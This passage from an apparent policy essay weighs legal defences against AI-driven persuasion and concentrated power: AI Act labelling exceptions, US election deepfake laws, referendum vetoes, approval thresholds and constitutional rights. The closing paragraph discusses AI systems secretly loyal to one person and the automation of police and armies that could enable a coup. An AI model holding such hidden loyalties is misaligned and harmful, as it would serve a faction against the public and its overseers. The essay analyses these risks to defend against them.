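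Exceptions and delays weaken some of these rules. Article 50 of the AI Act requires no label on AI-written text if a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility, so a company could avoid the label by having an employee read each article. A 2026 amendment also gave developers of systems already on the market a few extra months to start marking their output. The Act classes systems meant to influence elections or referendums as high-risk, but the duties for such systems don't apply yet.

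By the end of 2025, more than half of US states had laws on deceptive AI-made media in elections, but these laws may not survive in court. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two in California, one for violating free speech and the other for conflicting with a federal law that protects websites from liability for what users post. A US law requiring political chatbots to be accurate would probably meet the same free-speech objection. A law requiring disclosure of a chatbot's purpose would have a better chance of surviving a court challenge.

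### Rights to refuse

Better information and more convincing signals don't help if officials can ignore them. A binding right to refuse lets voters overrule them. Voters in Wilmington, Ohio, overturned the council's rezoning for a data centre by referendum, so they didn't have to convince the council that they opposed it. An operator facing such a vote gains nothing from fake letters unless they change how real people vote.

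The level of support a project needs affects how much it costs to get round the right to refuse it. Suppose 45% of residents support a project and, as in the earlier example from Kunievsky's model, the cost of persuasion rises with the square of the shift. Raising support to 60% would then cost nine times as much as raising it to 50%, so requiring 60% would protect residents considerably more, but it would also let a minority block something that most people wanted. Kunievsky allows for an elite that persuades people to accept a policy that is good for them, and a high threshold would make that harder too.

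Peru's experience suggests requiring several separate approvals, because Montesinos paid most where any single holdout could ruin him. If a project needs approval from the council, the residents and an independent water authority, an operator has to win over all three. The risk is that veto holders sell their approval for private gain, as the channel owners did, so a vote by many residents is safer than one official's signature. More vetoes also mean more delay, even for beneficial projects.

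A higher level of government can take these rights away. The national standard that Leading the Future wants would override state rules on AI, and a state can usually overrule its towns. Rights in a constitution are harder to remove, and it will be easier to put them there while governments still depend on people's work and taxes.

People could also secure a share of the profits from AI, as Norwegians did with oil, so that if they lost their income and influence as workers, they would still have an income and some influence as owners. Drago and Laine want to spread AI systems that make ordinary people more productive and to strengthen democratic institutions. They also want better defences against AI disasters, partly because fear of them is an argument for putting a few people in charge. Kulveit and colleagues are less hopeful and write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping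 the gradual loss of human influence.

A right to refuse depends on people who will enforce it. If a government automates its police and army, a court can still order it to respect a vote, but there may be no officers left to refuse when the government defies the court. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose rules against AI systems that are loyal to one person, independent checks for hidden loyalties, and training that makes AI refuse to help with a coup. These measures would replace some of the protection that disobedient soldiers provide, but they would also give a great deal of power to the people who train the systems and decide which orders the systems refuse.
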